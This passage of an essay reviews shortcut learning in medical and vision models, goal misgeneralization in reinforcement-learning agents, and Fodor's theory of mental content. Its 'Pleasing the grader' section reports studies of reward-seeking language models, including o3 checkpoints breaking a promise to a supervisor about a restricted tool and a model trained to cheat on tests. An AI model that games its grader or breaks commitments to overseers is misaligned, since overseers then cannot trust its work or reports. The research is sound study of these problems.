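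In a more extreme case, many early systems for detecting COVID-19 learned from positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources matched the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such systems using 408 positive X-rays and 112,120 from the negative source. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from elsewhere. They were responding partly to the metal or printed markers that show left and right, and swapping the markers between two images moved the predictions in the expected direction. DeGrave and colleagues also warned that a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut. If men are more likely than women to test positive at both places, a network that recognises a patient's sex will score better at both by using it.

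Later studies cover more diseases and kinds of data. In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) used 13 datasets with 207,487 patients, including heart traces, lung sounds and doctors' notes as well as scans. The average AUC was 0.87 at the source and 0.68 elsewhere, with drops ranging from 0.02 to 0.37. They also trained networks on scrambled data, for example by shuffling an X-ray's pixels until no anatomy was left. These networks should have scored about 0.5, the AUC of random guessing, but they averaged 0.73 on scrambled data from the source and 0.52 on scrambled data from elsewhere. So the datasets contained many clues that were unrelated to anatomy and almost useless at other sites.

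Reviews of the field find smaller drops, and suggest that a typical system does slightly worse on outside data while a substantial minority do much worse. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, which covers work from 2015 to 2019, reports an average fall of 6% in the 77 studies that allowed a comparison, with results ranging from a gain of 4% to a loss of 44%. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found a median fall in AUC of about 0.03, though only six studies met their criteria. They cite an earlier review of 86 algorithms in which 81% did worse on outside data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10.

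The newest results are mixed. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) describes a tuberculosis classifier that was nearly perfect on its source data and much worse on two outside groups of patients. But *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) reports tests of two networks on 25,554 X-rays from three sites, in which performance fell at one new site and rose at the other. One network's AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, where the radiologists' labels were probably more accurate. AUC measures how well a network ranks patients, but diagnosing them also requires a cut-off. With the cut-off that had worked at its original site, the same network detected 42% of the cases of fluid in the lungs at that site and less than 1% at Stanford.

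Not every drop in performance at a new hospital comes from a shortcut. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) examines the patients at a new hospital who resemble those in training, and concludes that some apparent failures are due more to a different mix of patients than to a faulty model. *Mask of Truth* found that networks trained on medical images with the relevant organ blanked out did little better than guessing on outside data, as one would expect if they had learned shortcuts. But networks trained on the organ alone often did just as badly, which background shortcuts can't explain. The drops at new hospitals are therefore best read as an upper limit on the harm from shortcuts that fail to transfer. An unknown amount must be added for shortcuts that transfer, because they cause no drop.

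Adding training data can worsen a classifier's performance. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) added outside collections, rich in abnormal scans, to a set of ordinary screening mammograms. Performance on ordinary screening fell each time, and fell further as more collections were added, because the network could identify almost perfectly which collection an image came from. Suleman and colleagues, however, found smaller drops for systems trained at several centres. Using varied sources helps when it breaks a link between source and diagnosis, but it can create such a link if the sources have very different rates of disease.

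### Models that read and see

Large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, seem to use shortcuts even though their developers train them on huge and varied collections without choosing a particular set of labels. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts among the 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o got wrong. They had the model pick out the errors that a spurious correlation might explain. It picked 1,717, and human reviewers agreed about 194 of these. In one, a person holding an umbrella led the model to say that it was raining, although the sun was shining.

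The researchers then generated pictures with and without the suspect feature and kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered some model's accuracy by at least 30 percentage points. On the original pictures for these cases, the best of 15 models scored 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. This comparison is a little unfair because a strong model had already failed these questions. The generated pictures are better evidence. When the misleading feature was present, the models scored 30 to 50 points lower than on ordinary questions.

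Model size made no consistent difference. The 90-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 did worse on the original pictures than the 11-billion one, while the larger of two Qwen models did better than the smaller. Warning GPT-4o about misleading features raised its score from 16% to 42%. Training on varied examples helped more. After a small Qwen model was trained on some of the correlations, its accuracy on others that were not in its training rose from 35% to 78%, although its general performance dropped by 14%. Yang and colleagues concluded from this drop that models partly depend on shortcuts for their ordinary success. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, but the training experiment suggests that a model can learn to avoid shortcuts in general.

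Studies of text give more examples of shortcuts than measurements of how common they are. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) found classifiers that judged whether news was fake, or a remark sarcastic, partly by the length of the text. It explains that the usual test, training on 80% of a dataset and testing on the other 20%, misses this because the shortcut is equally present in both parts. In *Truth over Tricks* (2025), changing the sentiment of a text made most of the tested misinformation detectors less accurate, while changing its style lowered some scores and raised others. *Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents* (2025) cites earlier findings that large language models rely on negation, word overlap between sentences, and position.

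Benchmarks for the strongest models can have the same flaw. *BenchMarker* (2026) looks for faulty multiple-choice questions by asking three strong language models to answer from the choices alone. Models do much better on items they can answer this way, but slightly worse on items the toolkit classifies as having shortcuts. When models answer without the question, they may therefore sometimes be working out what it must have been, which is hardly a shortcut in the usual sense.

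### Whether large networks converge

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives more reason for hope. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as the idea that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow and improve, even if one learned from pictures and another from text, because both are approximating the same reality. If this is right, look-alike features should become rarer. A quirk of one dataset, such as red cloth under ripe mangoes, is unlikely to recur in another, so what the networks share should be mostly real structure.

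*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but acknowledges that nobody agrees on what the networks are converging to. Researchers compare two networks by giving both the same inputs and checking, for instance, whether they place the same inputs close together. Critics doubt these measurements because larger networks can score higher on some of them by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected for this by comparing the scores with those for randomly shuffled pairings. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the upward trend in overall similarity then largely vanished, but larger networks still agreed increasingly about which inputs are close neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself may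 have removed the overall trend, because of how it handles the choice of layers, and that the question is still open.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) raises a different objection. It studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that training made them less alike. On a scale where 1 means identical, untrained models scored 0.864 for similarity and trained ones scored 0.612. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared designs and shared data.

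Shared training data is the serious difficulty for the question of look-alikes. The four networks that mistook feeders for hummingbirds agreed with one another despite their different designs, but they had all learned from ImageNet. Large language models also learn from overlapping text, so they could converge on the same shortcuts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this with Fodor's disjunction problem, the problem of explaining why a state that both horses and cows on dark nights can trigger means "horse" and not "horse or cow on a dark night". Agreement between two networks doesn't show which of these either one represents. Convergence would be better evidence against shortcuts if it held between networks trained on data with different spurious correlations, and if the features they shared still worked when those correlations no longer held.

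### Counting classes and counting mistakes

The two broadest searches give very different figures. About a quarter of ImageNet's classes had a harmful look-alike, but the human reviewers confirmed a spurious correlation behind only 194 of GPT-4o's answers, or 0.35% of the questions. Better models may explain part of the gap. Most of it probably comes from counting classes in one search and answers in the other, since a class can have a look-alike that people rarely photograph.

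The 0.35% figure is also very rough, because GPT-4o selected which of its errors the reviewers saw and may have missed many that shortcuts caused. It got 20% of the questions wrong, so the share it got wrong because of a shortcut is between a fraction of a percent and 20%. Even an exact figure would apply only to questions like these. A model that links umbrellas with rain will rarely be wrong in a rainy country but often wrong in one where people carry parasols, much as the seabird's error rate depends on how much plastic is in the water.

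We can't get a rate from most of the other studies. Sagawa and colleagues chose the 95% figure in Waterbirds, and the COVID-19 datasets were arranged in nearly the worst possible way. These studies show that shortcuts are easy to produce, and the hospital reviews suggest that serious failures in the field are a minority, though not a small one. If we count occasions, mistakes due to shortcuts could well be infrequent for a large model in familiar settings.

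Fodor also needed exceptions to be unsystematic, and the evidence on that condition is much clearer. Networks of four different designs misclassify the same empty feeder, and Zech and colleagues could make a hospital shortcut stronger or weaker by changing the rates of disease in the training data. Anyone who knows that the only feeders in a training set had hummingbirds at them can predict which photographs will cause errors.

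## Agents that learn a proxy goal

An agent with the wrong goal can take a long series of skilful actions towards something nobody wanted, whereas a classifier that mistakes an empty feeder for a hummingbird gives one wrong label. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this kind of agent failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguished it from the more familiar failure in which an agent in a new situation stops doing anything sensible.

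To tell these failures apart, we have to decide whether an agent is pursuing anything at all. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path an agent takes in a new situation. Either it was trying to maximise some reward function, or it was following a rule with no particular aim. If the first explanation makes the path more probable but the agent earns little of the intended reward, it has misgeneralized its goal. They calculated these probabilities for a small grid world, but in their larger experiments they judged by what the agents did.

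### Coins, gems and keys

The best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points, 10 in all. In training it always lay at the far right, next to a wall, and a computer generated the levels so that agents could not rely on a few memorised routes. Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places within reach. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. This happened in training runs with different random seeds.

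The coin had always been beside a wall, so the agents might have learned to head for the wall rather than to go right, though further tests favoured "go right". But that described only the actor, the part of the network that chooses moves. The critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, had learned to associate reward with a place.

Similarly, after training with the cheese always in the upper right corner, the mouse ran to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

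In another version of the maze, the mouse learned to find a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere, and then had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way. Whether this was a mistake depends on what the designers wanted, because if they wanted the mouse to find yellow things, it had learned the right goal.

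In the last of these games, an agent earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. The spare keys were useless, and collecting them lowered the score because later rewards counted for less. The proxy was a means to the intended goal, and the agents kept pursuing it after it stopped being useful. Langosco and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but left them caring more about food and love.

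### How much variety it takes

In the coin experiment, agents were much more likely to pursue the coin in the test when only 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and more variation helped further. An agent that ignored coins would lose at most 2% of its reward in such training. Under the theorem about ordinary training, a finished network can still have a loss that small, but in this game training mostly removed it.

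Even agents that had only ever seen the coin at the end of the level missed a moved coin less often than an agent unable to see coins would have. They may have learned to respond slightly to the coin, which further training could build on, much as the bird classifiers had learned about birds but gave them too little weight.

The proxy goal was harder to train away in the maze. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the corner, and enlarged the region from one experiment to the next. The mouse gradually got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. A likely reason is that a mouse that runs to the corner ends up close to any cheese nearby, so it loses little reward by doing so. An agent that jumps over a coin halfway along a level, by contrast, gets no reward for that coin. A few levels that separate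 two goals sharply may therefore help more than many that separate them slightly, though the experiments used different games and weren't designed for this comparison.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether a program could find the useful levels by itself. In computer-generated grid worlds, they compared ordinary training with training against the worst case, in which an adversary picks the levels. Ordinary training produced agents that pursued the proxy goal. Worst-case training made this less common, especially with the more advanced methods, but did not eliminate it.

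These methods need levels where the goals lead to different behavior. When no such levels are available before deployment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to research on agents that detect an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert what to do, with a penalty for asking. Such an agent is much like the gardener who can't tell elms from beeches and relies on somebody who can. But the gardener already knows that elms and beeches are different trees, while an agent that has only seen cheese in the corner must notice that cheese on the other side of the maze is a reason to ask.

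### Predicting a goal from its history

If training history determines which proxy an agent learns, researchers should be able to predict the proxy without waiting for a failure. Brown and Young tried this with agents that fetched coloured shapes in small mazes. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goals, and they trained one agent on each. They then trained copies of each agent, one copy for each red or black object, which added 96 agents with two stages of training. They put each of the 108 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, across 100 attempts for each of 276 pairs. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that no agent had encountered in training.

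Nothing in training had rewarded any particular choice between two such objects, so the agents could have chosen erratically. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If an agent's scores are 2 for a red cross, 1 for a red ring and 0 for a black ring, it should choose the cross over the red ring 73% of the time and over the black ring 88% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred the cross to the red ring, the red ring to the black ring, and the black ring to the cross. Brown and Young fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right for about 90% of those pairs. This shows that the agents had fairly consistent preferences, but not that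 those preferences could be predicted from training.

But the preferences did follow from training in regular ways. Suppose an agent learns to fetch a red cross and then a red ring. It values red more than the second stage alone would have taught it to, and it values rings much less than it would have if the two goals had not shared a colour. Red already leads it to the ring, so it has little need to learn the shape. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". A rat that has learned that a tone predicts a shock learns little about a light that later comes on with the tone.

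Brown and Young took inspiration from psychologists' models of such learning. Their method describes an agent by a few numbers that determine which objects it prefers. It imitates training by changing these numbers in small steps, each making the imaginary agent more likely to reach its goal, and then uses the final numbers to predict the agent's choices. The method includes an adjustable setting because real agents don't learn to reach their goals perfectly. To test the method, they added agents that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze, bringing the total to 298 agents.

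The method accurately predicted the agents' choices, even for kinds of training not used to fit it. Its few settings also have a natural meaning, such as how similar two features are for the network. Within these mazes, what an agent would pursue in a new situation was not due to chance in its particular training run. Brown and Young deliberately chose a toy problem, and nobody knows whether so few settings could predict the behavior of a large language model.

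A prediction that holds in one set-up can still fail in another. Brown and Young's agents usually relied more on shape than on colour, as did image-processing networks in earlier work. On that basis, one would expect the mouse that had learned to find yellow lines to choose a red line over a yellow gem, but it chose the gem. Which features stand out depends on the network and the particular objects, so the training history alone is not enough to predict what an agent will choose.

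### Pleasing the grader

Language models learn partly by reinforcement too. The model attempts a task, such as writing a program, and a grader, often another program, scores the attempt. The model might learn to do what its users want or what the grader will approve, and we can't tell these goals apart by watching it on correctly graded tasks.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. The work was a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Their test doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else.

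They could simply have told a model what the grader liked. But a capable model may disbelieve an odd claim in its instructions, or recognise it as a test. So they trained the model further on invented articles, textbook passages and academic papers that treated the claim as an established fact. One copy of the model read, for example, that graders prefer one way of writing loops in the programming language Python while users prefer another. A second copy read the opposite. The measure is

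grader gap = how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy uses it

where the style is the one that the grader prefers in the first copy's documents and the user prefers in the second copy's. If the first copy uses it 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The comparison is necessary because documents about a style can make a model use it more, whoever they say prefers it. A model might also conclude that users like whatever graders like. Setting the grader against the user, and then reversing their preferences, reduces both problems.

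The researchers applied this to checkpoints saved at different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over three matters of coding style and 14 sets of tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, the gap between the two changed comparatively little, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

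The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives figures for a more serious choice, in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then can't finish its task without it. Some copies had read that graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had read the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
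|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to the rate at which the late checkpoint broke its promise before it had read any of the documents. So the documents about finishing the task hardly changed its behavior, while the documents about honesty changed it a lot. One explanation is that the model already expected graders to reward finished work. The pattern was similar in a second test, where refusing to falsify regulatory reports has bad consequences for the model.

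To check the method, Højmark and colleagues also tested it on models whose leanings they knew. They trained three copies of an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to flatter the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, one each. On a set of short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each copy favoured. Another version of the same model, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, averaged a gap of 86 points on one point of style, compared with 33 for the original.

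The gap can understate reward seeking, and this weakness in the test is hard to remove. Some models recognise the conflict between user and grader as a trap and side with the user because they expect graders to approve. Such a model would look well behaved while still seeking reward. The size of the trend also varied between sets of tasks.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3 with the same method and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. The replication was one person's project on a training course, so it can't overturn the result for o3, but it does count against assuming that reinforcement learning always makes a model seek reward. Olmo 3 has probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, which may explain the difference.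 Only tests on more training runs could settle whether it does.

### When variety favours the proxy

Designers could fix the coin agent by moving the coin, but a wider range of tasks doesn't obviously fix a reward-seeking model, because every new training task also comes with a grader. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores as well as one that cares about users, so training doesn't favor the model that cares.

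Grading mistakes make the problem worse because passing a program with a hidden flaw trains the agent towards the proxy, unlike the exceptions in the coin game, which train it away.

Variety may even encourage reward-seeking, and the toy model in *Physics of RL* shows how this could happen. On each task, a model either reasons about what will earn reward, with probability p, or relies on habits specific to that task. Its expected reward is

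p × (reward when it reasons about reward) + (1 − p) × (reward when it relies on habit)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 0.001 and that reasoning about reward succeeds 70% of the time and habit 40%. If both can improve equally easily, the push towards more reasoning about reward is p × (1 − p) × (0.7 − 0.4), or about 0.0003. The push towards better habits is (1 − p) × 0.4 × (1 − 0.4), or about 0.24, which is 800 times as large. With a single task, good habits will therefore develop long before reasoning about reward becomes common, and such reasoning will lose its advantage.

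If the same training is spread over 1,000 unrelated tasks, the habits for each task get a thousandth of the practice, so the push towards them falls to 0.00024. A tendency to think about reward still gets a push of 0.0003 if it carries over completely from one task to another. It now grows about as fast as the habits and can become common while they are still poor.

This result assumes that reasoning about reward helps at the start and carries over better than ordinary skill. Many useful abilities, such as arithmetic, also carry over, and a model that has them may gain little by thinking about the grader. The post warns against taking the details seriously until someone has tested them, and notes that a model can earn high reward without representing reward.

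Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning selects traits much as evolution does. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* uses the Price equation, with which biologists divide a change in a trait's average level into the effect of selection and the effect of changes in the trait itself. The researchers tracked three internal features of a language model as it trained on school mathematics problems. At the start, one feature tended to accompany correct answers, one tended to accompany wrong answers and one was neutral. The researchers held the features' scores fixed so that only selection could change the averages. Over 20 training steps, each feature's initial link with reward indicated whether its average would rise or fall, but not by how much. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors at several AI organisations, presents a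 formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and the researchers confirmed it across different training set-ups.

Reward-seeking isn't the only goal that could spread like this. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should also take seriously a family of related motivations that would do as well in training. For example, a model's goal might be to score highly on the present task, or to be the version that its developers keep. So even if an experiment showed that a model was not serving its users, it wouldn't show which goal the model was pursuing instead.

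### Applying Fodor's conditions to goals

Fodor could set exceptions aside if they were infrequent and unsystematic. For goals, we don't know how frequent the exceptions are, mainly because researchers built the ambiguity into most of the experiments. Langosco and colleagues put the coin at the end of every level, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues rarely included levels that separated the goals. Their failure rates indicate what happens under those conditions but are little help in estimating how often the conditions arise.

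The o3 run is closer to a natural case, since it was not designed to produce a reward-seeker. But the conflict between grader and user came from the researchers' documents, and nobody has measured how often the two conflict in ordinary work. In tests chosen to elicit reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints acted on what they thought a grader wanted in 39% to 42% of transcripts. Højmark and colleagues also cite a figure from more ordinary conditions, during training at Anthropic. There, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, though a model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it.

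The answer probably differs between kinds of proxy. Agents learn a crude proxy, like a corner of the maze, only when it almost always coincides with the goal in training, and the coin experiment suggests that a few exceptions can weaken it. Crude proxies may therefore be uncommon in agents with broad experience. The grader's approval is available as a proxy in every graded task, and the usual remedy of adding more varied tasks doesn't rule it out. How often models adopt it is still an open question, as the difference between o3 and Olmo 3 shows.

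The other condition fails much more clearly. If proxy goals were accidents, agents trained in the same way with different seeds should have pursued different things, but the coin agents kept going right. Brown and Young could predict an agent's preferences from a list of the objects it had learned to fetch, and the o3 checkpoints moved towards the grader as training continued. When two goals earn the same reward, reward can't select between them, but ease of learning, earlier training and usefulness across tasks can, and they push towards the same goal in run after run. Flawed grading also rewards the proxy directly. These causes are regular even when nobody knows enough about them to predict the result, as with the mouse that chose the gem.

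This also makes a low rate less reassuring. A carver who confuses two minerals doesn't make other carvers confuse them, but developers can run thousands of copies of one trained network, all with the same goal. If that goal is a proxy, the copies may behave correctly for months and then all go wrong in the same way when the situation changes.

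## Whether a shortcut is a twin-earth case

Fodor's argument depends on exceptions being unsystematic, and by exceptions he meant cases in which one inner state goes with two different contents. Shortcuts make networks fail in regular ways, but a system can fail regularly without being an exception of this kind. For example, a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high still measures temperature.

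### Four descriptions of one failure

Consider again the mouse that always found cheese in the top-left corner during training. Its designers now put the cheese on the far side of the maze, and it runs to the corner anyway. There are at least four ways to describe what has gone wrong:

- The mouse's goal is to reach cheese, but an exact duplicate with a different history or different surroundings has the goal of reaching the corner. The two would be a twin-earth case.
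- The mouse has a single goal that covers cheese and the corner alike, because it can't tell them apart. This would be a case of indiscriminable kinds, as jadeite and nephrite are for someone who calls both of them jade.
- The mouse's goal is to reach cheese, and it makes a mistake about where to go. This would be plain error, like that of a prospector who takes pyrite, or fool's gold, for gold.
- The mouse's goal has been to reach the corner all along, and its designers guessed wrongly when they said that it was after cheese.

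Only the twin-earth description gives one inner state two contents. The prospector is wrong about the pyrite only because he is thinking of gold, so his thought has a settled content. Someone who lumps two minerals together has one state with one content, though a geologist would call that content mixed. If the designers guess wrong, the mistake is theirs and doesn't give the state a second content.

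Counting shortcuts is therefore not enough to count twin-earth cases. Choosing between the descriptions requires knowing what the mouse can tell apart and what gives its states their content, and experiments can settle only the first.

### What the mouse can tell apart

If someone offered Oscar a glass of H2O and a glass of XYZ, he would have no reason to prefer either, because nothing in his senses or memory distinguishes them. When the cheese is in one place and an empty corner is in another, the mouse goes to the corner. It responds differently to the two, so they are not look-alikes for it as the liquids are for Oscar. The cheese and the corner merely coincided in the training mazes. The network's input also changes when the cheese moves, because the map shows the cheese on another square.

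So the mouse's case doesn't involve indiscriminable kinds, and the mouse is a poor match for Oscar after his spaceship trip. Oscar would go on drinking and washing as before, and nobody without a laboratory would notice anything wrong, whereas the mouse's designers notice at once. Other agents with proxy goals resemble the mouse in this respect. The CoinRun agents ignored the coin and went to the end of the level, and the o3 checkpoints treated graders and users differently once invented documents had given the two opposite preferences.

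It is harder to say whether an image classifier with a shortcut is a twin-earth case. A network that answers "hummingbird" to both birds and empty feeders may still register the difference internally. The pictures differ in thousands of pixels, and engineers who retrain only the last layer of a network with a shortcut often find that the earlier layers had learned the intended feature. The classifier may well have the information it needs to separate birds from feeders but not use it, whereas Oscar has nothing inside him that could separate the two liquids.

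The networks from the cheese team and the corner team are a closer parallel to Oscar and his twin. They end up with the same weights because both reward programs gave the same reward at every step. Chalmers, in *Twenty-First Excursus*, counts two speakers as twins if their cognitive systems have the same functional organisation and functional states, and they have the same conscious experiences. Twins need not match atom for atom, so Oscar qualifies despite the water in his body. The two networks would meet the functional condition even if they ran on different makes of chip.

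"Inside" still has to be defined carefully. Chalmers discusses Justin Fisher's example of creatures whose brains work properly only because pulses of cosmic rays hit them every hundredth of a second. For a moment, one of their brains could physically match the brain of a creature that lives without pulses, even though one creature is driving and the other is playing the saxophone. Chalmers suggests that internalists should compare creatures that share local dispositions as well as structure. Networks need the same condition. The same weights will produce different behaviour if one program treats a network's third output as "up" and another treats it as "down", so the inside of a network has to include the program that runs it.

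Two networks can behave alike without being twins. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes 20 experiments in which pairs of networks with different training histories were trained on the same final data. Most pairs came to behave alike but still differed internally, and in one test the difference remained after 50,000 further updates. Two networks that take the same shortcut may therefore be far from duplicates. The case of the two mice is artificial but useful, because any difference in content between them must come from their history or surroundings.

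### Why Fodor's theory gives twins the same content

Informational semantics faces the disjunction problem. If a fox in poor light triggers someone's inner symbol for dogs, the theory has to explain why the symbol means "dog" and not "dog or fox".

Fodor's solution was asymmetric dependence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains it, a symbol means dog if three conditions hold:

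1. It is a law that dogs trigger the symbol.
2. Anything else that triggers it does so only because dogs do. If dogs stopped triggering the symbol, foxes would stop too, but if foxes stopped, dogs would go on triggering it.
3. This dependence holds now, and is not just a fact about how the person acquired the symbol.

The last condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a trained dog salivate only because food did so first, but that doesn't make salivation a symbol that means food.

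Aydede argues that these conditions give Oscar and his twin the same content. To avoid a dispute about whether XYZ is possible, he sets the case among two communities in separate parts of one wood, before modern chemistry. In outline, the argument is this:

1. Oscar and his twin are duplicates, so they have the same dispositions to apply their symbol for water.
2. Each would apply it to either liquid.
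3. For Oscar's symbol to mean H2O alone, XYZ would have to trigger it only because H2O does, and not the other way round.
4. But both liquids trigger it through the same look, taste and feel. Any change in Oscar that stopped one from triggering it would stop the other as well.
5. The dependence therefore runs both ways, in Oscar and in his twin.
6. So both symbols mean "H2O or XYZ".

Fodor's two answers were that XYZ doesn't count if it is too far away to reach, and that people have a policy of using "water" only for things of the same kind as water. The first answer draws an arbitrary line between near and far, and it also conflicts with his explanation of how people can think about unicorns, which was that unicorns would trigger the right symbol if there were any. If XYZ drops out of the meaning of "water" because nobody can ever meet it, unicorns should drop out of the meaning of "unicorn"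 for the same reason.

The answer about policy is circular when applied to thoughts rather than spoken words, because a policy is itself a state with content and so can't help explain where content comes from. Fodor saw this and said that what matters is which liquid the symbol would track if people could tell the two apart. Aydede's point about learning chemistry also counts against this version, because Fodor's own third condition requires the dependence to hold among the dispositions Oscar has now.

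The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection that critics have raised to Fodor's test. Suppose people have a symbol for jade but can't tell its two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, apart. Under the test, the symbol can't mean jadeite, because nephrite's power to trigger it doesn't depend one-sidedly on jadeite's, and it can't mean nephrite for the corresponding reason. It can't mean jade in general either, because breaking its link with jade would break its link with each mineral, and breaking either of those would break its link with jade. The symbol fails the test for every candidate meaning, but Fodor offered his conditions only as sufficient for content, so it might still have a meaning on other grounds.

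Brook and Stainton trace the problem to two notions of information in Fodor's book. On the causal notion, a symbol's content comes from what has actually caused it, so Oscar's symbol and his twin's differ in content. On the nomic notion, which Fodor preferred, the content comes from what would trigger the symbol, whether or not it ever has. Twins seem to be a problem only on the causal notion. Someone might object that Oscar's disposition is linked to H2O and his twin's to XYZ. Brook and Stainton reply that two dispositions differ only if the two men would act differently in some circumstances, and Oscar and his twin never would.

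### Corners, feeders and magnetic bacteria

Suppose that some state inside the mouse network marks one square as the place to head for. In every training maze, that square is the top-left corner and has the cheese on it. In other mazes, the network still marks the corner, and it marks the cheese's square only if the cheese happens to be in the corner. The dependence here does run one way, so on Fodor's theory the state means the corner. It means this in both networks, because they have the same dispositions. This is therefore not a twin-earth case, and the cheese team guessed wrongly.

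Fodor's theory gives a different result for the hummingbird classifier. Birds without feeders and feeders without birds both trigger its answer. Feeders came to do so only because the ones in the training photographs had hummingbirds at them, but this dependence is historical, just as Pavlov's bell came to trigger salivation only because it had been paired with food. After training, feeders would probably still trigger the answer even if birds stopped doing so. The answer then either means "hummingbird or feeder" or has no content that the theory can supply. In both cases the network is not mistaken about an empty feeder, which is awkward for a theory that Fodor designed to allow for mistakes.

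These verdicts are based on every situation that the laws of nature allow. Aydede uses an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske to show what happens when fewer situations are considered. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the Northern Hemisphere the field slopes downwards to the north, so bacteria that swim north along it leave the oxygen-rich surface water, which is toxic to them, and reach the oxygen-free sediment. One can take the magnets to carry information about the direction of magnetic north or of oxygen-free water.

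Whether the magnets track magnetic north or oxygen-free water seems to depend on which places one considers. Bacteria moved to the Southern Hemisphere would still swim north, which there means up, and the oxygen would kill them. So if one considers the whole planet, the magnets track magnetic north. But the magnets of a bacterium moved from the Aegean Sea to the Norwegian Sea would still point it towards oxygen-free water, and the same is true of any number of other northern seas. If one considers only the Northern Hemisphere, the link with oxygen-free water is as lawful as a local link can be. Both ways of drawing the boundary are consistent, and Aydede thinks the choice depends on what one wants to explain.

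Not all the bacteria behave as they do in the example. Hussain describes the usual pattern, in which northern bacteria seek north and southern ones seek south, so that both swim down. But researchers sampling a pond on Cape Cod between 2003 and 2005 found high concentrations of bacteria that swim south when there is too much oxygen, according to the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits*. Dretske's argument requires only that some bacteria fit the pattern, but the discovery suggests that a region in which two things always go together may be smaller than it looks.

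Moving the mouse's cheese is like moving the bacterium across the equator. The network's state tracks the corner across all mazes, but in mazes like those in training it tracks the corner and the cheese equally well, so restricting attention to those mazes doesn't by itself give a reason to prefer either. Even so, the two networks aren't twins, because they trained in the same mazes and differ only in the rule that rewarded them.

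### What the reward was for

Teleosemantics does take that rule into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes the philosopher Ruth Millikan's version, in which a state means whatever it had to correspond to on the past occasions when using it helped an organism enough to preserve the mechanism that uses it. For example, a frog darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Its inner signal means frog food, because darting out the tongue helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of it.

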